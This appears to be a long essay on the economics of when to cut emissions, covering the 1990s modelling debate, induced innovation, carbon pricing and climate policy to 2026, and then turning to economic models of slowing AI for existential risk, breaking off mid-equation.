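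Flexible timing of emission cuts, combined with worldwide trade in emission rights, lowered the cost by more than 80 per cent. Trade alone lowered it by well over half, so timing accounted for only part of the saving. The best path still required some early cuts, because a fixed total of emissions limits how much can be delayed. Richels and colleagues also wanted governments to invest in cheaper substitutes for fossil fuels, so the two sides agreed about early research but disagreed about whether it could replace early cuts.

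### Grubb's "steady walk"

Michael Grubb, of the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, replied in the same volume. He agreed that rushing into immature technology would waste money. But he argued that better insulation and more efficient cars cost very little, and that governments could adopt such measures at once and add others as they became cheap. He called this a "steady walk", as opposed to years of research followed by a sprint.

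Grubb's main objection was that delaying limits on emissions would also delay cheap low-carbon technology. In most countries, companies spend far more on research than governments do, and they spend it on products they expect to sell. The cost of wind energy fell threefold during the 1980s, when California maintained an artificial market for it. Limits on emissions would therefore turn energy companies' research towards low-carbon products.

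Established technologies also keep their lead by attracting most of the research. Engineers in Central Europe developed refrigeration with hydrocarbons in the 1930s, but it declined once chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) took over the market. Manufacturers took it up again only when governments banned CFCs for destroying ozone.

Grubb pointed out that the slow path requires the world to build at least as much carbon-burning equipment as it had in 1996. The existing fossil-fuel plant would wear out over forty years and need replacing, and emitting another 4 billion tonnes of carbon a year would require additional plant.

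This is less of a problem than it sounds if the ceiling really is 550 parts per million, because emissions on this path fall by only about 2 billion tonnes, less than a fifth, in the forty years after the peak, and most power stations would wear out in that time anyway. But Grubb estimated that a world that followed the slow path until 2020, and then found it had to stay below 450 parts per million, would have to scrap or convert more than two-thirds of its carbon-based equipment within thirty years. Grubb also doubted that governments that had put off action for decades would then impose such a change.

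Delay makes cuts cheaper in today's money, but it also brings the harm closer, and the argument from interest applies to that harm too. By Grubb's reading, temperatures on the slow path would rise more than 20 per cent faster over the following fifty years. Richels and colleagues thought the difference in warming between their own two paths would be negligible, because the concentrations stayed close together.

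Grubb was right that the models cited to support delay could not test the main objection, because all of them assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate. Wigley objected that the *Nature* paper was mainly scientific and contained no economic modelling. Richels and colleagues accepted that assuming a fixed rate might exaggerate the cost of cuts, but thought it could also understate it, because faster progress in energy might draw researchers away from other industries. Grubb thought there was little evidence for that.

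### Inertia and an unknown ceiling

Grubb's point about changing course was easier to test, and Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, did so with DIAM. This is the experiment mentioned earlier, with ceilings of 450, 550 and 650 parts per million. DIAM minimises the cost of staying below a ceiling, and the cost in any year depends on two things:

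cost ∝ x² + D²A².

Here x is the share of emissions cut, A is the increase in that share since the previous year, and D is the number of years the energy system typically takes to change. Raising the cut by one percentage point in a year costs as much as holding a 50 per cent cut for that year if D is 50, or a 20 per cent cut if D is 20. Because the yearly cost of change rises with the square of A, reaching a given cut in twenty years instead of forty doubles the total.

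Ha-Duong and colleagues found that the usual models behaved as though D were about 20, roughly the average life of cars, appliances and power stations. They thought 50 was more realistic, because roads, buildings and city plans last longer and new energy sources had taken about fifty years to grow from 1 per cent to half of their potential. The ranges in the table cover both values of D and discount rates of 3 and 5 per cent.

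| Ceiling, in parts per million | Best cut in 2020 | Extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 450, known from the start | 19–24% | 25–72% |
| 550, known from the start | 3–7% | 2–10% |
| 450, 550 or 650, known in 2020 | 9–14% | – |
| The same, known in 2035 (one run) | 21% | – |

If the ceiling is known to be 550, waiting until 2020 adds at most a tenth to the cost, so Wigley, Richels and Edmonds were nearly right about the question they asked. If 550 is only the average of three possible ceilings, the best cut in 2020 is two to three times as large, because switching late to the 450 path costs much more than cutting more than the 650 path required. Even with low inertia and a high discount rate, the assumptions closest to the usual models, the best cut rises from 3 to 9 per cent.

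DIAM's technology improves by 1 per cent a year regardless of policy, so early cuts do not speed up learning in the model. They are still worthwhile because they avoid a rush later. Research does little to replace them unless it also makes it cheaper to change equipment quickly. This result depends on treating the ceiling as absolute.

### Progress from research and progress from use

Induced innovation, the technical progress that a policy brings about, can come from research or from use, and the two affect the first step differently. Suppose the danger in the example of ten units of precaution is certain, so the world must take all ten in two stages. Without progress, it should take five in each stage, at a total cost of 50.

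| How later units become cheaper | Best first step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| They do not | 5 | 50 |
| Time or research halves the cost | 3.3 | 33.3, plus any research |
| Each early unit takes 10 per cent off the original cost | 4.5 | 36.9 |
| The cost halves once the world has taken 6 early units | 6 | 44 |

A research programme that halves later costs is worth up to 16.7, but it makes early precaution less attractive. Learning from use gives planners a reason to wait for lower costs and a reason to act early to lower them. In the third row, waiting is better, but by less than with research. In the last row, costs fall only after a good deal of early experience, and planners should start with more than half.

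Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 abatement in the presence of induced technological change*, proved the same pattern in a climate model. When knowledge comes from research and governments have a fixed target, induced innovation shifts some abatement from the present to the future. When knowledge comes from use, theory alone does not determine the direction of the shift.

In Goulder and Mathai's simulations, induced innovation hardly changed the timing of abatement in either case, but it had a larger effect on cost. Goulder (2004) reports in *Induced technological change and climate policy* that it lowered the cost of meeting a 350 ppm ceiling by 51 per cent, a 550 ppm ceiling by about 30 per cent and an 838 ppm ceiling by 7 per cent. When planners instead weighed cost against harm, research lowered their abatement costs by only 2.3 per cent. Policies that induce innovation are therefore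 well worth setting up for a strict target, but the prospect of cheaper technology is a weak reason to cut more or less this year. Goulder and Mathai's planners cut emissions by less than 1 per cent in the first year.

Manne and Richels, whose earlier work had supported delay, added learning from use to their own model in 2002. According to Goulder, they assumed that the cost of a new source of electricity starts at 9.6 cents a kilowatt-hour and falls by 20 per cent each time the world's cumulative production from it doubles, until it reaches a floor of 5.5 or 3.5 cents. At that rate, cumulative production has to grow about sixfold to reach the higher floor and about 23-fold to reach the lower one. Learning cut the cost of a 550 ceiling by 42 or 72 per cent, depending on the floor, mostly because emissions grew less even without a climate policy. But the best policy cut global emissions by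 only about 1 per cent in the first ten years.

Later researchers traced part of the disagreement to how the equations represent learning. *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018) distinguishes learning that multiplies the cost of each further cut by a factor, the common choice, from learning that subtracts an amount from it. The multiplying form favours delay and a lower initial tax, as in the third row of the table. Ha-Duong and colleagues had expected inertia and learning together to justify even larger early cuts, but when Schwoon and Tol combined the two, learning had little effect on early abatement and may have reduced it.

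*Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change* (Coppens, Dietz and Venmans, 2025) gives the strongest recent support for Grubb. It estimates from more than 700 published scenarios how fast abatement costs fall, then solves one model twice, first assuming costs fall with time alone and then assuming they fall with use. When planners weigh cost against harm, the best initial spending on the last tonne of carbon dioxide cut is $73 higher if costs fall with use. Nearly all of the difference is a subsidy for installing clean technology, and the carbon tax is lower than it would be if technology did not improve. This supports one kind of early action, buying technologies whose cost falls with use.

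Under a fixed temperature limit, however, Coppens and colleagues showed that the best policy cuts emissions somewhat later when technology improves than when it doesn't, even if the improvement comes from use. In most of the 22 families of climate models they surveyed, technology still improved by itself. Several of those that included learning from use left out the benefit of early use when calculating the best policy. Modellers had therefore only partly dealt with Grubb's complaint after nearly thirty years.

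### Steering research towards clean technology

Research can also improve fossil fuel technology. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues built a model in which scientists choose each year whether to improve clean or dirty machines. Improvements build on earlier ones and are more profitable in larger markets. Fossil fuel starts with better machines and a larger market, so in the model scientists keep working on it, its lead grows, and without intervention the result is environmental disaster.

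If clean and dirty energy are close substitutes, a temporary policy can prevent environmental disaster. Subsidies for clean research and a carbon tax shift scientists from dirty to clean technology, and once clean technology has caught up, they keep working on it without further help. If the two kinds of energy are weaker substitutes, the policy has to be permanent. If the economy needs both, only an end to growth avoids disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues thought close substitution the most plausible case, since power from a wind farm does the same work as power from coal, provided people can store and transmit it.

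Suppose that research improves a technology by 2 per cent a year, and that all research now goes to fossil fuel technology. Ten years of delay widen its lead over clean technology by 22 per cent. Even if every scientist then switches to clean technology, closing the gap takes ten extra years, and the economy grows slowly while it relies on the weaker technology.

This implies that governments should redirect research immediately, as the best policy in the numerical example did. When substitution was easy, this conclusion held across different discount rates, which is unusual in this literature. The case for early cuts is weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax to reduce current emissions, but they warn that a tax high enough to also redirect research would do needless damage, so they recommend using mainly subsidies for that purpose.

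The model assumes that existing knowledge makes the next discovery easier, as do most models of this type, according to Coppens and colleagues. That assumption is contestable, because in the cost curves that engineers observe, each further gain takes more experience than the last. If clean research has diminishing returns, clean technology would take longer to catch up than the model implies.

Governments can also announce a carbon price before they charge it. Using a model built with Stephen Schneider, Goulder compared a surprise tax of $25 a ton in 2010 with a slightly lower tax that was announced ten years ahead and cut total emissions by the same amount. The announcement reduced the economic cost by about a third, because makers of alternative energy began their research immediately. Companies will do this only if they believe the tax will come, and Grubb had doubted whether governments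 that delay would keep to their plans.

### Patents and prices

Much evidence now shows that prices affect research. The economist David Popp found that higher energy prices led to more American patents for energy-saving inventions between 1970 and 1994. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) compared car makers' patents in 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less petrol and diesel engine technology. Companies that already held petrol and diesel patents also tended to file more of them, which is the lock-in that Grubb described.

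Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, estimated the effect of a carbon price by using the rules of the European Union's carbon market, which covers only industrial sites that meet certain criteria. The market increased low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10 per cent. Those companies did not patent less in other fields, which counts against the worry that clean research displaces other research, at least within the same company.

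However, companies outside the market did not respond, and total low-carbon patenting in Europe rose by only about 1 per cent. The two figures together suggest that regulated companies produce about a tenth of Europe's low-carbon patents. A carbon price on power stations and factories reaches few of the people who invent solar cells or batteries. A government would probably get more inventions sooner by paying for research or buying the products, though patent counts do not show how far costs fell.

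Electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90 per cent less in 2024 than in 2010, at a little over 4 cents a kilowatt-hour. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and about $110 in 2025. Gillingham and Stock (2018) wrote that incentives to buy clean technology had arguably caused part of such falls in cost. They noted that manufacturers keep only some of the benefit of what they learn, so a subsidy that looks expensive per tonne of emissions avoided today can still be worthwhile.

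Coppens and colleagues treat solar cells as the clearest case of learning from use, and think the cells would still be expensive if nobody had installed them on a large scale. Batteries are a mixed case. Manufacturers first improved lithium-ion batteries for phones, which would have happened without climate policy, but electric cars need larger and more powerful batteries, which improve faster when people buy the cars.

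The cost of a technology can fall as its sales rise without the sales causing the fall. Nebojša Nakićenović, in the 1996 proceedings, reported that each doubling of experience lowered the cost of various energy technologies by 10 to 30 per cent. He also fitted the same kind of curve to American carbon emissions per dollar of output, which fell by 24 per cent with each doubling of total emissions, though the emissions presumably did not cause that fall. Solar capacity grew roughly fiftyfold between 2010 and 2024, which at 20 per cent per doubling would explain a fall in cost of about 70 per cent. Research, cheaper finance and larger factories may account for the rest of the fall, and some of those gains also depended on sales.

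Carbon prices probably played a small part in the growth of solar power, since they were low or absent in most of the world at the time. Governments mainly supported solar by guaranteeing a price for its electricity or subsidising its installation. This fits the result of Coppens and colleagues, in which nearly all the extra early effort is a subsidy for using the technology.

The fall in solar costs partly supports each side of the 1996 dispute. A country that waited until 2024 could buy solar power for a tenth of what it cost in 2010, the kind of saving Wigley, Richels and Edmonds expected from delay. That price was possible largely because Germany, China and others had bought panels when they were expensive. Waiting can therefore be the cheapest choice for one country even when it would be costly for the whole world to wait.

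## What governments did about emissions after the 1990s advice

In the mid-1990s, most climate-economy models supported a small worldwide carbon price that would start at once and rise over time. Governments have not adopted one. In 2026 they charge for less than a third of emissions, and the United States is leaving the treaty under which they might have agreed on a worldwide price.

### Treaties without a price

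Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and the US Senate approved it that October. The parties agreed to hold greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but did not specify that level. Rich countries agreed only to aim to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000. But the parties endorsed the reasoning behind a hedge, agreeing that scientific uncertainty was no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

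President Clinton proposed an energy tax in February 1993. It would have charged 25.7 cents per million British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat) on most fuels and 59.9 cents on oil, or roughly $10 per tonne of carbon for coal, $18 for gas and $30 for oil. These rates were at or above the carbon price of $5 to $10 per tonne that most of the Stanford models later gave for 2000. The tax was an imperfect carbon price because it also applied to nuclear and hydroelectric power. The House passed it by 219 votes to 213, but senators from Clinton's own party objected, and Congress settled for a tax of 4.3 cents a gallon on motor fuel.

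The European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy in 1992, on condition that competitors such as the United States and Japan did the same. European tax measures require unanimous agreement among member states, and their ministers never agreed on the proposal.

Four months before the 1997 Kyoto conference, Yohe and colleagues noted in *Fixing global carbon emissions* that Nordhaus, Manne and others implicitly assumed efficient decisions for the whole globe. American senators, however, were thinking about competitors. In July 1997 they voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel opposing any treaty that bound rich countries without scheduled commitments from developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

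The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in December 1997, did not meet the Senate's conditions. Industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008 to 2012, while developing countries took on no limits. The protocol limited emissions in one group of countries for five years, whereas the modellers had recommended a price on emissions in every country, with no end date. Clinton never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001, President George W. Bush rejected it, citing the exemption of China and India, harm to the economy and incomplete science.

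The European Union went ahead, choosing emissions trading partly because this policy did not need a unanimous vote. Since 2005, power stations and factories have had to hold a tradable permit for each tonne they emit. Governments issued too many permits at first, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. After the financial crisis, it stayed below €10 for years. Reforms that withdrew surplus permits helped lift it above €80 in 2022. European governments did strengthen their weak initial policy, but it took them more than a decade.

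The United States came close again in June 2009, when the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey to cap emissions and trade permits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected a permit to cost about $13 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2015, close to the $11 or so that Nordhaus's 2008 book recommended for that year. Senate leaders gave up on the bill in July 2010 without a vote.

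### Paris and the American reversals

In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments stopped trying to negotiate each other's emissions limits. They agreed to hold warming well below 2 degrees, and each country sets its own pledge and renews it every five years. The cycle resembles the act-then-learn approach, but no country has to tighten its pledge in response to bad news, and none faces a penalty for missing it.

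The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. President Trump gave notice again on his return to office, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025). He also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 Convention and from the IPCC in a White House memorandum of 7 January, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The exit from the Convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second United Nations notice (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether a president can withdraw from the treaty unilaterally.

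In February 2026, the EPA also repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for most federal limits on them, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The repeal ended emission standards for vehicles. In March, 24 states challenged the repeal in court, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

The United States sent no official delegation to the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reported that American lawmakers and governors went anyway and, encouraged by Democratic gains in that month's congressional elections, promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement. The United States has now left the agreement twice and may rejoin it a second time, so investors have little idea what carbon will cost in ten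 years.

### Prices beside the models

The number of carbon taxes and trading systems has reached 87, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). They cover just over 29 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and raised $107 billion in 2025. New systems have started in India, Japan and Vietnam, according to Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (2026), and the average price has doubled since 2016.

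The average direct carbon price of $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide falls to about $6 when spread over all emissions, because 71 per cent of them have no direct price. The equivalent figure in 2016 was below $3, when the average price was $10 and coverage was lower. In Yohe's model, planners who knew in 1995 that the mild case was true would charge about $10 per tonne of carbon in 2026, in 1990 dollars. That is about $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide in today's money, as American consumer prices are roughly two and a half times their 1990 level and a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. After thirty years, the world has therefore almost reached the price that Yohe's model gave for the mild case.

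This comparison leaves out fuel taxes, efficiency standards and clean energy subsidies, which reduce emissions, and fossil fuel subsidies, which increase them. Prices also vary widely around the average. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* (2026) puts the average in Europe and Central Asia at $68, while the US federal government charges nothing.

### Emissions beside the models

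Emissions ended up closer to the hedge than prices did. Yohe counted only carbon from fossil fuels, whereas the usual headline figures also include cement, gas flaring and sometimes deforestation, which must be removed before comparing the two. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) puts 1990 emissions from coal, oil and gas at 5.91 billion tonnes of carbon. Yohe started from 5.86, so the definitions match well.

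| Billion tonnes of carbon | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yohe, no policy | 5.86 | 7.30 | 8.80 | 10.17 | 10.32 |
| Yohe, best policy if the mild case is certain | 5.86 | 7.25 | 8.52 | 9.70 | 9.83 |
| Yohe, smaller hedge (0.25% chance of both extremes) | 5.86 | 7.14 | 8.35 | 9.24 | 9.34 |
| Yohe, largest hedge (5% chance of both extremes) | 5.86 | 7.02 | 8.02 | 8.62 | 8.68 |
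| Actual coal, oil and gas | 5.91 | 6.58 | 8.56 | 9.44 | 8.93 |

In 2019 the world emitted 7 per cent less than Yohe's median path without policy, and slightly more than the smaller hedge allowed. The model's 2019 column is a straight-line estimate, because Yohe gave figures only for every tenth year. It is a fairer comparison than 2020, when the pandemic cut fossil emissions by more than 5 per cent.

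Carbon prices did little to lower emissions. Actual emissions were 10 per cent below the no-policy path in 2000, largely because the Soviet economies had collapsed. They grew by 30 per cent over the next decade, against 20 per cent in the model, as China burned more coal. Growth slowed again after 2010 as cheap gas replaced coal in American power stations and governments paid for wind and solar power.

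Yohe's figure for the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide in 2020, with the largest hedge, was 420 parts per million. The actual concentration did not pass that level until about 2023. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a concentration of 427.7 parts per million in 2026 and a 0.4 per cent fall in fossil emissions, partly because the conflict in Iran has disrupted oil supplies. Emissions also fell in earlier crises and then recovered, as CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) shows, so one year's fall does not establish a peak.

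### What planners had learned by 2020

The Stanford experiment assumed that the uncertainty would end just after 2020, and the evidence on climate sensitivity did improve at about that time. The IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees in both 1990 and 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 degrees, with a best estimate of 3, after researchers combined the temperature record with evidence from ancient climates and from clouds.

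The new range for climate sensitivity is half as wide as the old one, but most of the narrowing came at the bottom. The IPCC still allows about a 5 per cent chance that sensitivity is above 5 degrees, which is close to Yohe's bad case of a 5 per cent chance of 4.8 degrees. A planner who waited until 2020 would have learned that sensitivity is very unlikely to be as low as optimists hoped, but would still have had to insure against the bad case at about the same odds. Hope had estimated that halving the range for a related measure would be worth about $10 trillion if governments acted on it. There is little sign that any large emitter changed its pledge because of the new range.

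In the models of the 1990s, it was more valuable to learn about damage, which is still as uncertain as ever. In the latest version of DICE, 3 degrees of warming costs about 3 per cent of world output, roughly double the 1990s estimate. In 2024 the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that one degree of warming lowers output by 12 per cent. Another prominent study that year, in *Nature*, projected a 19 per cent loss of income by mid-century, but its authors retracted it in 2025 after critics found problems including faulty data for Uzbekistan. If anything, the gap between respectable estimates is now wider than the gap between the forum's median and its bad case.

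Researchers learned more about how much the world is likely to emit late in the century. Morris, Sokolov and colleagues (2021), in *A Consistent Framework for Uncertainty in Coupled Human-Earth System Models*, put median warming by 2100 at 3.5 degrees in their reference scenario, compared with 5.7 in an earlier study with the MIT model. Both the economic and the climate assumptions had changed between the two studies. According to *Good news on climate change*, the highest standard scenario would add 2.2 trillion tonnes of carbon by 2100, with emissions averaging nearly three times the present rate. A medium-low path is the most likely under current policy, according to *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023).

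Yohe gave an 18 per cent chance to futures in which yearly emissions pass 43 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100. Such futures now look very unlikely, but knowing this at the time would have changed Yohe's early carbon price by only a few dollars.

### Nordhaus's rising price

Nordhaus's recommended carbon price changed far more than the official range for climate sensitivity. The table gives the optimal price from successive versions of DICE, or the social cost of carbon, which nearly equals that price when policy follows the model's optimal path.

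| Published | Year the price applies to | Price as published | Per tonne of carbon dioxide, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1995 | $5 per tonne of carbon | about $4 |
| 2008 | 2005 | $27 per tonne of carbon | about $12 |
| 2014 | 2015 | $19 per tonne of carbon dioxide | about $31 |
| 2017 | 2015 | $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide | about $47 |
| 2024 | 2020 | $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | about $65 |

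Some of the rise is expected, because the carbon price increases over time in every version. But the 2014 and 2017 figures are for the same year, and the 2017 figure is 50% higher. For 2020, Yohe's model gave a price of about $5.50 in today's money without a hedge, and the latest version of DICE gives twelve times that.

Nordhaus and the economist Lint Barrage produced the latest version together, using higher damage estimates, lower discount rates and a new carbon cycle in which more carbon dioxide stays in the air. No single discovery accounts for the change, and much of it reflects judgement.

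The hedges of the 1990s are small compared with $65, DICE's current ordinary best guess. Yohe's largest hedge for 2020 was worth about $17 in today's money. Even planners who had known since 1995 that the high-damage case was true would have charged only $41.

### Did the models give cover to delay?

Critics made this charge at the time. The economist DeCanio, who had studied why companies pass up profitable energy savings, objected to models in which any cut in emissions must cost the economy something (*Economics of Climate Change*, 1997). If companies waste energy, a model that assumes they don't will overstate the cost of early action.

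The modellers also had the attention of people in power. Nordhaus spoke at MIT's *Workshop on Global Climate Change*, whose guests included John Sununu, who had resisted binding emissions limits as chief of staff to the first President Bush. In 1999 Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol's costs would be about seven times its benefits. Opponents of Kyoto could cite that figure without mentioning that Nordhaus and Boyer wanted a carbon tax instead. The historian Benjamin Franta has documented how, from the 1990s onwards, consultants paid by the oil industry produced high estimates of the cost of climate policies and left out the benefits.

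Governments did much less than the models recommended. If they had followed Manne, Nordhaus or Yohe, there would have been a worldwide price on emissions in 2000. The two American measures that came closest to such a price, in 1993 and 2009, were about the size the models supported, and both failed while the president's party held both houses of Congress. A larger recommended price would hardly have won more votes, and American policy did not strengthen as Nordhaus's recommended price rose.

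The social cost of carbon that American agencies use when they write regulations is the clearest case of a model feeding directly into policy. In 2010 the government set it at $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide by averaging DICE and two other models. A low figure justifies weaker rules, so the charge has some force here. Yet later changes to the figure followed elections more closely than research. The first Trump administration cut it to between $1 and $7, mainly by counting only harm within the United States and discounting more heavily, and in 2023 the Biden administration's EPA raised it to $190.

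### Free-riding and domestic politics

A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each has a reason to let others act. *Climate Science and National Interests*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology in the 1990s, warned that coordinated action could break down. The EPA officially adopted a version of this argument in 2026. It concluded that keeping vehicle emission standards would be futile because ending all emissions from American vehicles would barely change global temperature, according to the law firm Taft's account of the repeal. The same reasoning would excuse almost every sector of every country from cutting emissions.

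A rough calculation suggests that free-riding would produce roughly the average carbon price that exists. It assumes that a tonne does $65 of harm, that each country suffers a share of the harm equal to its share of fossil emissions, and that each sets its price by its own harm alone. China, with 32 per cent of emissions, would then charge about $21, the United States $8 and the European Union $4. The emissions-weighted world average would be between $8 and $9, compared with an actual figure of about $6.

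European governments price carbon emissions at many times the level their own countries' share of the harm would justify, while the US federal government prices them below the level its share would justify. Domestic politics explains these differences better than national self-interest does. Every motorist can see the cost of a carbon tax, while its benefits are spread thinly over decades. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after a change of government. Canada returned most of the money from its federal fuel charge to households and still abolished the charge in April 2025. The US Congress found it easier to subsidise clean energy, which it did in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, but a later Congress cut back many of those subsidies.

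Free-riding and domestic politics therefore explain most of the failure to adopt a worldwide price. The models probably made delay more respectable, and their low prices weakened some American rules, but it is hard to name a vote that failed because of them. Different advice might still have worked. Modellers gave governments a price to aim for but said little about how to keep other countries from undercutting it. In 2015 Nordhaus addressed that problem by proposing a club of countries that would share a carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. The European Union now has a narrower version, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and several other goods, which took full effect in January 2026. Exporters can deduct any carbon price they have already paid at home, which gives their governments a reason to collect the money themselves.

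## Economic models of when to slow or restrict AI

Since 2023, economists have built models of AI that resemble the climate models of the 1990s. Planners in these models weigh faster economic growth against the chance that AI causes a disaster, and precaution reduces that growth. In a few of the models, planners decide once and learn nothing afterwards, while in others they learn about the danger and choose again.

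### Growth against the risk of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones set out the best-known single-decision model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Jones supposed that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year that society uses it, and that each year of use also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Planners choose how long to use the AI, and the best moment to stop is when

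v = g/δ.

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, so v is now about 6. As people get richer, v rises because extra consumption matters less to them.

If δ is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so planners should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so they should never start.

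How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and each doubling of consumption halves the remaining distance to it. Planners then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

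In a second version, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI. Either growth then rises permanently from 2 to 10 per cent a year, or consumption immediately becomes infinite. Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking, with and without a halving of the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halves | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
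| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies only a small existential risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because an extra year of life keeps its value however rich people are. Jones's planners discount the future at 2 per cent a year, and half of that reflects the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 per cent and makes a future of constant wellbeing worth a third more, which by itself would justify a 25 per cent risk.

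Caring more about distant generations can make planners more or less careful, depending on whether people also live longer. With a lower discount rate and no gain in lifespan, the risk planners would accept in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when γ is 2. If the death rate also halves, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because so many future people would live longer.

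These last results depend on treating extinction as no worse than the deaths of the individuals involved. Jones acknowledges that many people think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. The model also compares AI now with no AI ever, which leaves out the option of delay, even though medical progress that arrives ten years late still helps everyone alive by then.

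### The cost of a year's delay

Jones mentions that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered, and the second version of the model can be used to calculate the loss from waiting. If the extinction risk is 3 per cent, γ is 2, and AI brings 10 per cent growth but no gain in lifespan, using the AI now is better than never using it, because the risk is below the 4.9 per cent cutoff. For planners, waiting a year is only as bad as adding 0.14 percentage points to the extinction risk.

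If they spend that year testing the AI, and the tests never give a false alarm, the delay is worthwhile as long as the tests have at least about a 5 per cent chance of exposing a real danger. If AI would also halve the death rate, some people it might have saved die during the delay, so the tests need a 28 per cent chance. A second decision date can therefore justify a short pause where going ahead would otherwise be better, even if the tests are fairly poor.

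An online essay with a similar title, *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends Jones's model to decisions about pausing AI. Its author reported in August 2025 that the original code had missed the best solutions, and that in some cases the corrected code gives a pause as the best one.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that companies will develop AI anyway and asked what share of income, s, society should spend on making it safer. The best share satisfies

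s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage fall in that risk from spending 1 per cent more, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and consumption is about $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. With a cautious η of 0.01 and a δ of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

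Jones's full calculation uses a 1 per cent risk that arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP |
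|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Planners also value one future generation | 29.5% |

For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Even 1 per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. The model's assumptions about the effectiveness of spending affect the answer about as much as the size of the risk does. Its planners set their spending once and learn nothing along the way, so the model can estimate how much to spend on precaution but not the value of being able to revise that amount.

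### Slow adoption while evidence accumulates

The closest counterpart to the act-then-learn climate models is the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024). Each sector of the model economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology will turn out to be disastrous with probability μ. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

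Planners learn only from the passing of time. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming:

change in μ per year = −λμ(1 − μ),

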